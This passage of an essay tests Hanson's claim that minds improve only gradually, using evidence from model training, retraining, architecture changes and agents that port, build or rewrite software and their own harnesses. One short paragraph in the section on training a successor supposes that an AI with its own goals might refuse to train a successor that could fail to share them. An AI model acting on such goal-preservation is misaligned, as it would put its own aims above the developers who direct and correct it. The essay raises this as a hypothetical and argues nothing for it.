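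*No Second Run* gives a further reason to distrust small trials. Running trials at increasing sizes assumes that only the size changes. If a company is also changing the architecture, the data and the training software, enough trials may cost as much as the run they are meant to protect. The developers therefore used their two trials to find faults, not to predict final scores.

Even the results of a long training run can be hard to interpret until the next stage is done. The developers saved copies of their model during training and gave each copy the same brief fine-tuning. In one group of 13 copies, the copy that ranked first before fine-tuning came third afterwards, and the sixth-ranked copy came first. The copies all come from a single model, so this doesn't test different recipes, but it does show that a change can look useless in the first stage of training and still be worth keeping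 for the second.

Training can also become unstable with little warning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) looked for signs that preceded sudden jumps in the loss and found that the overall size of the weight updates gave no useful signal more than about ten steps ahead. Developers can resume from a saved copy, so an unstable run need not be a total loss, but they may not be able to prevent the instability.

### Trained weights

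The weights of a finished model are a separate case, because no engineer designed the links between them. Whitney's list of features of integral systems gives some reason to expect them to be closely interdependent. Researchers can test this by disabling parts of a model one at a time and then together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. A few attention heads supply the name, and backup heads take over if those fail.

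Disabling eleven of these heads one at a time reduced the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67. Disabling all eleven together reduced it by 1.30, about half of its original value of 2.57. When the researchers disabled a random set of eleven heads together, the effect was about equal to the sum of their individual effects. For this task, then, the model is only partly interdependent, because a few heads depend strongly on one another and most do not.

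Removing an attention head does little damage while a backup head can replace it, so judging each head separately underestimates its importance. Engineers who deleted several apparently useless heads could find that the model had suddenly lost an ability.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found that removing small sets of attention heads from language models raised accuracy on particular tasks. SmolLM3's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, while the gains on three other tasks were between one and three percentage points. Each gain came from a search for heads whose removal helped with that task. The figures do not show how the removals affected the model's other abilities, so they do not establish that the model improved overall.

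Model edits that look harmless alone can contribute to serious damage when they accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used two popular methods to change individual facts stored in a model's weights. As they made more edits, the model gradually lost earlier edits and some of its general abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

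Merging combines the weights of several models. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different settings from the same starting point. The average was often better than the best single model, which would be very unlikely if every weight depended closely on the exact values of all the others. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav et al., 2023) found that models fine-tuned for different tasks interfere with each other when merged if training has pushed the same weight in opposite directions. Merging therefore works best for models that share a starting point and have not moved far from it. It is much less promising for combining two separately trained designs.

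### Which parts can change separately

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of change, based mostly on small models and a few large training runs.

| Part | What has to change with it | Where researchers need to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty data source or processing step | Usually nothing | In a run long enough for the fault to affect the model's output |
| Learning rate and weight decay | The optimizer and the size of the model | On small models, if a reliable scaling rule exists |
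| Experts, normalisation and similar refinements | Often nothing, though gains may overlap | On small models first, then in combination |
| Optimizer | Its settings, and sometimes attention or the balance between experts | In a fairly large model |
| Basic architecture | Much of the recipe | At several sizes, to see whether the gain grows |
| Stability and balance over a whole run | Several settings at once | Only in a run of nearly full size and length |

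Most of these links are weak, but the optimizer affects many other components, like the frame of the machine in the cost model. Even so, the known repairs were fairly small. The developers of Kimi K2 added one mechanism, and *No Second Run* adjusted a handful of settings. If these cases are typical, engineers have to change a few components together but can leave most of the recipe alone. Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together, which would then be difficult but possible.

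These cases may not be typical, because developers publish successes more often than failures. A reader can learn that Muon needs QK-Clip because somebody found that remedy and trained an impressive model with it. A company that found no remedy and abandoned its optimizer had much less reason to write a report. But developers also have little reason to describe the many changes that caused no trouble, so it is hard to say whether the published record makes AI systems look more or less interdependent than they are.

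OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full training recipes of their leading models, or how many changes they tried, how many failed only when combined with others, and at what model size those failures appeared. More open developers also leave gaps. *Kimi K2* mentions targeted experiments for each of its four main kinds of data, but the passage gives no results for them.

Some of the missing evidence may not exist even inside the companies. A four-run test of a leading model would take four full training runs, and according to *No Second Run* most projects can afford only one. Karpathy wrote on X that all the leading laboratories would use groups of agents to tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones (Fortune, 2026). He acknowledged that this would be much more complicated than his own experiment, which had 630 lines of training code. The laboratories' records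 of which ideas failed when moved to larger models would be the best available evidence of how interdependent their systems are.

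## Retraining as an alternative to redesigning by hand

Hanson assumes that somebody has to get the interdependent details of a mind right. In today's AI systems, engineers write a training recipe, and training sets the billions of weights. If engineers change the recipe, they can train again, and the weights all adjust together to fit the new design. This is probably the strongest reply to Hanson, because it could hold even if the details are as numerous and interdependent as he thinks.

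A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training handles interdependence. Its output is *a* × *b* and the correct output is 12, so the best value of each weight depends on the other. The weights start at 2 and 3, which gives 6. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the squared error, then adjusts both weights slightly to reduce it. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 2.36 and 3.24 after one step and settle at about 3.1 and 3.8.

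Now suppose an engineer changes the design so that the output is twice the product. The old weights give 24 instead of 12. Four more steps of the same procedure bring the output back to within 0.01 of 12, with weights of about 2.1 and 2.8, which the engineer did not have to work out.

Training a real model follows the same procedure with far more weights. It changes the weights gradually, as Hanson recommends, but it adjusts them all at once and calculates which way to move each one. The searchers in Kauffman's model had to try changing one component at a time and see what happened.

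### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees with Hanson that minds are very complicated, calling their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But he concludes that researchers should stop trying to build those contents by hand and instead build only general methods that can discover them, chiefly search and learning, which keep improving as computing power gets cheaper.

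Sutton supports this with examples from the history of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He argues that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

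Sutton chose these examples and does not count cases where general methods failed. He acknowledges that modern vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across an image. He describes the change in language processing as a gradual one that took decades. His history therefore supports the claim that people need not design the contents of a mind, but it doesn't show that they can improve one quickly.

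Sutton's argument does not affect Hanson's first premise, that minds consist of intricately dependent parts. It weakens the second, because there may be a compact theory of how to find the details of a mind even if there is no compact theory of the details themselves. The third premise, that nobody knows enough to choose many good changes at once, no longer matters for the weights, since nobody chooses them, but it still applies to the training recipe.

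The conclusion that minds improve best by gradual change depends on what counts as a part. An engineer who changes one line of a training recipe and retrains may get a model in which every weight is different, so the change is small if the parts are lines of the recipe but a complete redesign if the parts are weights.

### Google Translate

In 2016 Google replaced the large, working system behind Google Translate with a trained network (Lewis-Kraus, *The Great A.I. Awakening*, New York Times, 2016). Hundreds of engineers had built the old system over ten years. It split each sentence into fragments, looked them up in a large statistical table, and applied rules to correct word endings.

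In February 2016 the director of Google Translate guessed that a neural replacement might take three years. A month later, his team compared the old system with a neural prototype on English and French. A one-point improvement on BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with human ones, was considered very good. The prototype scored seven points higher, more than twice the gain his team had achieved in the previous four years. He suspended all projects on the old system. After nine months of work, the neural version went live in November for translation between English and eight other languages.

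*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that the system made 60% fewer errors on average than the one it replaced, though the human raters judged isolated, simple sentences. According to O'Reilly, Jeff Dean, who led Google's neural network research, said that 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000, but O'Reilly cautions that lines of code are a questionable measure. The 500 lines also relied on TensorFlow, Google's general machine-learning software, for much of what the program does.

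This is a good counterexample to the claim that large redesigns of interdependent systems fail. Lewis-Kraus reports that the switch improved quality about as much as the old system had improved in its whole lifetime. One reason may be that the engineers no longer had to make separate subsystems fit together. In a talk described in High Scalability's *Machine Learning Driven Programming*, Dean explained that complicated subsystems usually need a lot of complicated code to connect them, and that Google could replace the whole collection with one trained network.

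The change was less abrupt than it seems from the nine-month figure. Google's first neural translation model, from 2014, did poorly on sentences longer than about seven words. In late 2015, two engineers needed two months to reproduce its results on new software. In February 2016, translating a ten-word sentence took ten seconds, far too slow for a public service. By April, more than 30 people were working on the project, with at least 20 at any time running their own week-long experiments. One model began leaving out every number in a sentence.

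Some of the remaining problems arose because parts of the recipe depended on each other. Wu and colleagues found that deeper networks translated better, but simply stacking layers worked well only up to four, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. To use eight, they added connections that carry each layer's input past it to the next layer. They also split the network across several processors to train it faster, which meant only the bottom layer could process the sentence in both directions.

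Hanson told AI Impacts that a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works, and Translate is a good example. But people needed those insights only for the recipe, and found enough of them within about two years.

The redesign did not put Google far ahead. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Eric Lehman of Google recalls that deep learning "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. Google did well afterwards, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks. If other companies can train a competitive system without repeating a decade of hand-written work, retraining may speed up progress while making it harder for one company to stay ahead. That would weaken Hanson's case for gradual change, though it would support his case against a local explosion.

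### Tesla's driving software

Tesla made a similar change to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to the version 12 release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla replaced the system in two stages. Customers began to receive version 12 in early 2024, and, according to Fortune (2025), highway driving changed over at the end of that September.

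How much the change helped is less clear. People with knowledge of Tesla's internal tests told Electrek that the new version was smoother in some situations and worse in others. Drivers' reports to a tracking website later showed the distance between critical interventions in city driving rising from 21 to 40 miles, but the versions compared all used a trained network in cities already. On highways, progress looked much steadier once observers left out versions from before the change, so the change may have produced part of the apparent jump. Volunteers supplied these figures, and their routes may have differed between versions.

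Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated the software before its release. The car handled a roundabout correctly, and InsideEVs reports that Musk said no line of code described what a roundabout was. At a stop sign, however, the car slowed without stopping completely. A Tesla engineer remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely.

If a self-driving car's software were written by hand, a programmer could add a rule requiring the car to come to a full stop. With a trained network, engineers have to change the training examples or method, then check that the car has not become worse at something else. Retraining can therefore make a complete redesign easier but some small corrections harder, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Hanson's argument.

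### The spread of the Transformer

The Transformer is an example of a whole field changing its core architecture. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation. Unlike the LSTM, it could process all the words of a sentence at once during training. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, it scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, compared with 24.2 for the system of Wu and colleagues.

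Researchers soon adapted the Transformer to new tasks. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT used Transformers as general language models. By 2020 researchers were also using them to recognise images, by cutting each image into patches that the network could process much like words. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used related methods. Researchers could switch to the new design because training supplied new weights for each task, so they did not have to translate what an older network had learned.

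The Transformer changed less than its effects suggest. It kept attention, the division of rare words into pieces, and the connections that carry a layer's input past that layer, all of which were in Google's 2016 system. It also needed other details to match, such as a learning rate that rises gradually at the start of training.

In 2020 Google Translate began using a Transformer to read the original sentence but kept an older, faster kind of network to write the translation. The two halves were separate enough for Google to replace only one and retrain the whole system. Dean reported in a 2026 post that Google has since improved Translate further with its Gemini models.

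Google had published the design, so other companies could use it too. It still took several years to spread across fields, although a training run often took only days or weeks. People needed most of those years to see where the design might work, adapt it, and gather enough data and computing power. Retraining could not replace this work, though AI systems acting as researchers might do it faster.

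### Editing oneself and training a successor

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reads the algorithms it thinks with, finds a flaw and rewrites them. A model trained by today's methods has no comparable source code for its abilities. Its weights are more like a compiled program, which a computer can run but a programmer can hardly read. The readable code is the training recipe, and improving it does not make the AI itself more capable. Someone has to run the new recipe, which produces a successor.

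Retraining a model to test each new design makes every cycle of self-improvement expensive. If one test costs $2 million, a thousand tests cost $2 billion. Tests on smaller models cost less but can miss conflicts between components, and each generation still takes at least as long as a full training run.

An AI with its own goals might also have a reason not to train a successor, because it could not be sure the successor would share those goals. Checking the goals of a directly edited model might be no easier, since the effect of an edit can depend on billions of other weights.

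None of this rules out recursive self-improvement through successors, but it does undermine a common reason for expecting it to be easy: that code is much easier to change than a brain. Changing a few bits on a disk may not be inherently easier than changing a few connections between neurons. Programmers can edit today's software because it is simple compared with their own minds, and because programming languages let them describe it at a level they understand. An AI editing its own weights might have neither advantage.

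An AI model would still be easier to improve than a brain in other ways. Developers can try changes on copies, as with any software. They also know the procedure that produced the model, even if they do not understand the result. And they can train a new model in months, whereas a new way of raising children takes about twenty years to test. These advantages let developers experiment quickly without understanding the model well, though some experiments will still have to wait for results in the physical world.

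Systems that keep learning while people use them would blur the distinction between editing oneself and training a successor. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. Such an agent would change its own weights without first having to understand them. It would also have to avoid damaging what it already knows. Researchers caused such damage when they made many successive edits to the facts stored in language models.

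### Changing the architecture without starting over

Developers can sometimes change a network's architecture and keep most of its trained weights. OpenAI used this technique, which it called "surgery", repeatedly on OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. When the developers enlarged the network, they set the weights leading out of the new units to zero or nearly zero, so at first the network behaved almost as before. Further training then put the new units to use.

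Over ten months the developers made about twenty major changes of this kind to the network, the game or the training. They estimated that starting again after each one would have taken 40 months. After settling on a final design, they trained a new system from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computing power. The new system won 98% of its games against the old one.

Surgery saved a great deal of time while the developers were still looking for a good recipe, but starting over gave a better result once they had one. Perhaps the old weights had adapted too closely to earlier designs and were stuck at a local optimum. The new system also used the final recipe from the beginning, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the old weights.

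Later work on language models gives a clearer idea of the cost:

| Work | Change to the trained model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| *GQA* (Ainslie and colleagues, 2023) | Groups of attention heads share some of their weights, so the model writes faster | About 5% of the original computing power |
| *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki and colleagues, 2022) | Some layers become several specialised experts, which start as identical copies | About half of the original computing power |
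| *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick and colleagues, 2024) | A different mechanism, with a running memory, replaces attention | 3 billion tokens, against 150 billion for the original model |

The conversions that need the least computing power could shorten the self-improvement loop considerably. If the original training took 90 days, a conversion that needs 5% as much computing power would take four and a half days on the same machines. But these figures leave out the computing power used to train the original model and for earlier failed attempts at conversion. Replacing attention also left the model somewhat worse on standard tests than the original, although it could process long texts more efficiently.

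Conversion also biases the search for better architectures. A new design that can use the old weights will look good after a few days, while one that needs different weights may look poor even if it would perform better after full training. An AI company that tested new architectures only by conversion would tend to choose those closest to what it already had.

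## How well AI agents change systems with interdependent parts

Retraining adjusts a model's weights, but somebody still has to change the training recipe, the harness and the rest of the code. Hanson's third premise is that nobody knows enough to choose many good changes to such a system at once. AI agents might weaken this premise, because they can read a whole program quickly and try far more changes than a team of people could. In 2026 agents translated one large program into another language and built a second one from scratch, each in two weeks or less.

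### Translating a large program all at once

Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner, the only engineer on the project, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

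Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he has an interest in the result. But the new version is in public use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it.

Sumner deliberately kept the old architecture. The agents translated 1,448 files as literally as they could, following a written guide that paired Zig patterns with Rust ones. The old program already determined what each part should do, so nobody had to judge which changes would be improvements. The port is therefore weak evidence against Hanson's premise, which is about choosing good changes. It is much better evidence that agents can replace nearly all the parts of a working system together and get the new parts to work with each other.

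Sumner chose to translate everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the finished parts to the unfinished ones. When the agents had written all the new code, none of it worked. Even if each file had a 99% chance of containing no serious mistakes, the chance that all 1,448 files contained none would be about 1 in 2 million.

The port succeeded because most of the mistakes were easy to find. At one stage, Rust's compiler listed about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. Once the program ran, its tests exposed more faults, and within two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The calculation that gave 20 simultaneous changes a 12% chance of success leaves out such repairs, but in software an engineer can often keep a redesign and fix the parts that don't work with it.

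These repairs relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 of them, which together make more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. Sumner reports that his team skipped or deleted none. One engineer could not have carefully read a million new lines in 11 days, so porting a poorly tested program this way would have been much riskier.

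Even these tests missed some mistakes. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that checked a condition but also did necessary work. The Zig and Rust versions of the line looked almost identical, but Zig ran it in every build, while Rust left it out of released builds.

Sumner did change the structure in one respect. The Zig version compiled as a single unit, and he wanted the Rust version split into about 100 so that it would compile faster. These units could not have circular dependencies, which he calls the trickiest class of error. He had tried to remove them before the port, but some remained. For each piece of code involved, the agents had to work out where it belonged, write that down, and then move it. The hardest errors therefore came from changing the links between components, which Mozilla's developers also did in their 1998 redesign.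 The agents still resolved these errors within the 11 days.

### Building a compiler from nothing

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks in early 2026, with no old program to translate. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

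The agents were building a familiar kind of compiler. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted by Willison). As with Bun, the builders largely knew what a good result would look like.

Late in the project, the agents began to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini set up automatic tests to prevent this, but new features and fixes still frequently broke features that had worked. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. He does not report how often features broke.

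A simple calculation, which is not Carlini's, shows why such breakage matters so much. Suppose a program has *N* faults, and each repair creates *r* new ones on average. If *r* is less than 1, repairing everything, including the new faults, takes

*N* / (1 − *r*)

repairs. With 1,000 faults, that is 1,250 repairs if *r* is 0.2, but 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of faults never tends to get shorter.

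More or faster agents get through a finite list sooner, but they do not help when *r* is 1 or more. In that case the agents need a better understanding of how the parts affect each other, tests that reveal damage before they keep a change, or a more modular program. Interdependence could therefore stop even a fast AI researcher from making progress on a system it does not understand well enough.

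In the Bun port, the list of failing tests shrank quickly, so *r* must have been well below 1. In the compiler, *r* seems to have risen as the program grew. Interdependence may not be the only reason, because each of Carlini's agents started with no memory of earlier work beyond the notes and code others had left, and could have broken things in a modular program too. The limit also depends on the model. When Carlini gave earlier models the same task, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

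The agents had a different problem when building the Linux kernel. With hundreds of separate tests to work through, each agent could choose a different one. But building the kernel was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' work. As a result, 16 agents made progress no faster than one.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. Different agents could then look for faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these also required a technique called delta debugging.

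An engineer can find interactions of this kind with far fewer tests than there are possible pairs. Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and fails only if the new compiler handles two particular ones. There are 523,776 possible pairs, but she can put the files in order and start by using the new compiler only for the first half. She then includes more files if the kernel works and fewer if it fails, halving the remaining range each time. She finds the later file of the pair in ten builds and the earlier one in ten more.

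An AI company could search for two conflicting changes to a training recipe in the same way, because its old recipe is also a working reference. With 20 changes, it would need about ten runs, rather than the 190 needed to test every pair. But each run would require training a model, perhaps a large one, whereas Carlini's agents only had to compile a program and check whether it worked.

### Whether agents' code becomes harder to change

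A system that improved itself many times would have to work with code its predecessors wrote. If each generation left the code more tangled, *r* would rise and later improvements would take longer.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages and more complicated searches. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it later. At each checkpoint the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the hidden tests or its earlier reasoning.

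The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions, those with more than ten independent paths through them. They calculated each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a complexity of 200, and a function with 4 paths and 25 lines has a complexity of 20. A program with one of the larger functions and five of the smaller ones has a total complexity of 300, so its erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

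That is close to the average of 68% for the agents' programs. The average for 473 human-maintained projects was 34%. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. Completing a checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start.

The comparison with human projects is rough because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a young program, while many of the human projects were large and mature. Costs might also have risen simply because the programs became longer. Erosion measures how complexity is spread among functions, not how far a change in one function affects others, so it does not directly measure interdependence. A large function full of special cases is probably harder to change safely, but the study does not measure how often changes to such functions caused failures elsewhere.

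Agents could write tidier code when asked. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below that of the human projects. But the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions made the agents' initial code tidier but made little difference to how quickly it got worse.

Newer models have done only slightly better. The table gives scores from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, using the highest-ranked run for each model:

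| Model | Passed all tests, old and new | Passed all tests for the new checkpoint | Passed the new checkpoint's core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56% |

GPT-6 Astra fully passed 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. The agents usually got the main features right but missed requirements that were less obvious, which they had to infer without seeing the tests. Most failures are therefore not evidence of interdependence.

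The first two columns are more informative. Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of these its program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. Such a failure would be evidence that changes interfere with one another only if the agent had met the earlier requirement and then broken it. The leaderboard does not distinguish these failures from ones where the agent had never met the requirement.

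Models also differ in how they make code hard to change. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 tended to copy code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Copies can be changed separately, but an engineer has to find and correct a mistake in every copy. Shared abstractions avoid that work, but a change to one may affect everything that uses it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, developers who adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. This gain had disappeared after two months. The code's complexity, however, rose by about 42% and stayed high.

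Much of the extra complexity came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for size and other changes, He and colleagues found that adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9%. They also found that more complex projects added less code the following month, and estimated that a 42% rise in complexity would reduce new code by about 22%.

The rise in complexity was too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared, since complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel it. He et al. think that many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less, because speed stayed higher during months when developers were still adjusting its settings. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. The study therefore supports the claim that complexity slows AI-assisted work modestly, but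 it is not good evidence that complexity stops it.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

A coding agent can also edit its own harness. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

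One system started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent analysed its own test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. The modified agent then took a coding test. Over these rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gain came from changes to the harness, such as better editing tools.

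This experiment is closer to Hanson's premise than Bun or the compiler is, because the agents themselves had to choose which changes would be improvements. But they proposed one feature at a time and tested each new version, which is roughly the gradual approach Hanson recommends. The starting agent was also deliberately simple, so many improvements were probably easy to find.

Zhang and colleagues found that their system did better than one in which the original agent made all the modifications. This suggests that agents that had improved at coding were also better at making further improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires.

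The system kept an archive of every version that still worked and could edit code, even those that scored worse than their predecessors. When choosing a version to modify, it favoured those with high scores and few successors, but it could choose any version in the archive. Being able to return to earlier versions could help a search escape from a local peak. In Kauffman and Weinberger's example with three components, a searcher who has gone step by step from 000 to 111 is stuck, but an archive would still contain 000, and changing one component of 000 produces the best design.

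Zhang and colleagues report that keeping an archive led to better agents than building on one version at a time. But without the archive, each new agent was made by modifying the most recent one, even if an earlier one was better. This kind of search builds on harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so it could do badly even on a landscape with only one peak. The comparison therefore does not show whether weaker versions are better starting points than the best one.

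A fair test of the archive would run the Darwin Gödel Machine for the same number of rounds with the archive and with a rule that always modifies the best version. Karpathy's autoresearch uses a similar rule and found about 20 improvements in a row, but it worked on a different problem, so its result does not show how the Darwin Gödel Machine would have done with that rule.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built in the same year, provides another reason to keep weaker versions. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it addresses a mismatch between an agent's test results and its potential for further self-improvement by estimating that potential from the performance of the agent's descendants. Suppose one agent passes 50% of its tests and its descendants pass 45% on average, while another passes 40% and its descendants pass 55%. Choosing by the agents' own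 scores would favor the first, even though the second has produced better descendants.

Local peaks would produce this kind of mismatch, but there are other possible causes. An agent may score well on a small set of tests by luck, or it may be good at solving coding problems without being good at changing itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that progress in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on agents that are good at coding also being good at changing themselves. It also notes that people designed the procedure for proposing changes and that the agents could not alter it. *Hyperagents* lets the agents edit this procedure too.

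Agents may also choose better changes if they have more information. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) observes that earlier systems based each modification on one agent's attempt at one task, usually a recent failure. Its method uses controlled comparisons to find out which changes cause which effects. An agent that learned this way would be less like the blind searchers in Kauffman's model.

None of these systems shows that an agent can redesign the model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues left that to future work because training a model takes so much computing power. Testing a new harness needs no training run, so an agent can fail many more times than it could when testing a new training recipe.

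### Gains on parts and on the whole

Anthropic has reported a much larger effect from AI on a contained research task than on its research as a whole. In June 2026, it reported a speedup of about 52 times on the contained task, which involved training code. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of overall progress attributable to AI.

These figures measure different things, and the gap between them could arise without interdependence. Suppose AI made half of research work 52 times as fast and left the other half unchanged. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would be only 1.96 times as fast.

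The slower half might consist of waiting for computing power, or for people to review results and decide what to do next. It might also include repairing or repeating work that other changes had spoiled. Only this rework would be a direct effect of interdependence.

A shortage of computing power is a plausible explanation, because agents that write experiments faster still have the same number of chips to run them on. The Bun port and the compiler provide little evidence about this, since testing them did not require training a model.

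Bun shows that human review need not limit a large change. At least two other agents looked for mistakes in each agent's code, and Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real problems instead of checking every line himself. When the same mistake kept appearing, he changed the agents' instructions rather than fixing each case by hand. But this worked because the tests could show whether the program still did what it had done before. In AI research, people often have to judge whether an experiment addressed a useful question, and no existing set of tests can replace that judgment.

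The evidence for interdependence is weaker. Carlini's agents frequently broke features that had worked, and in SlopCodeBench many programs that met all the new requirements failed some of the old ones. Agents doing AI research therefore probably also spend some of their time repairing damage, but neither study shows how much. The large speedup on contained training code is equally consistent with Lambert's view that agents are best at improving a single number and with there simply being a bottleneck elsewhere.

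An AI company could tell from its own records whether computing power, review or interdependence was the main limit. If it were computing power, experiments that were ready to run would wait for chips. If it were review, finished changes would wait for people to check them. If it were interdependence, a growing share of the agents' work would go into repairing what other changes had broken, and *r* would rise as the agents made more changes.

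The explanations would still be hard to separate completely, because interdependence can cause the other shortages. If a company has to repeat half of its experiments because another team changed the recipe during testing, it needs 50% more computing power to get the same number of useful results. Buying more chips would relieve that shortage, even though interdependence caused it.
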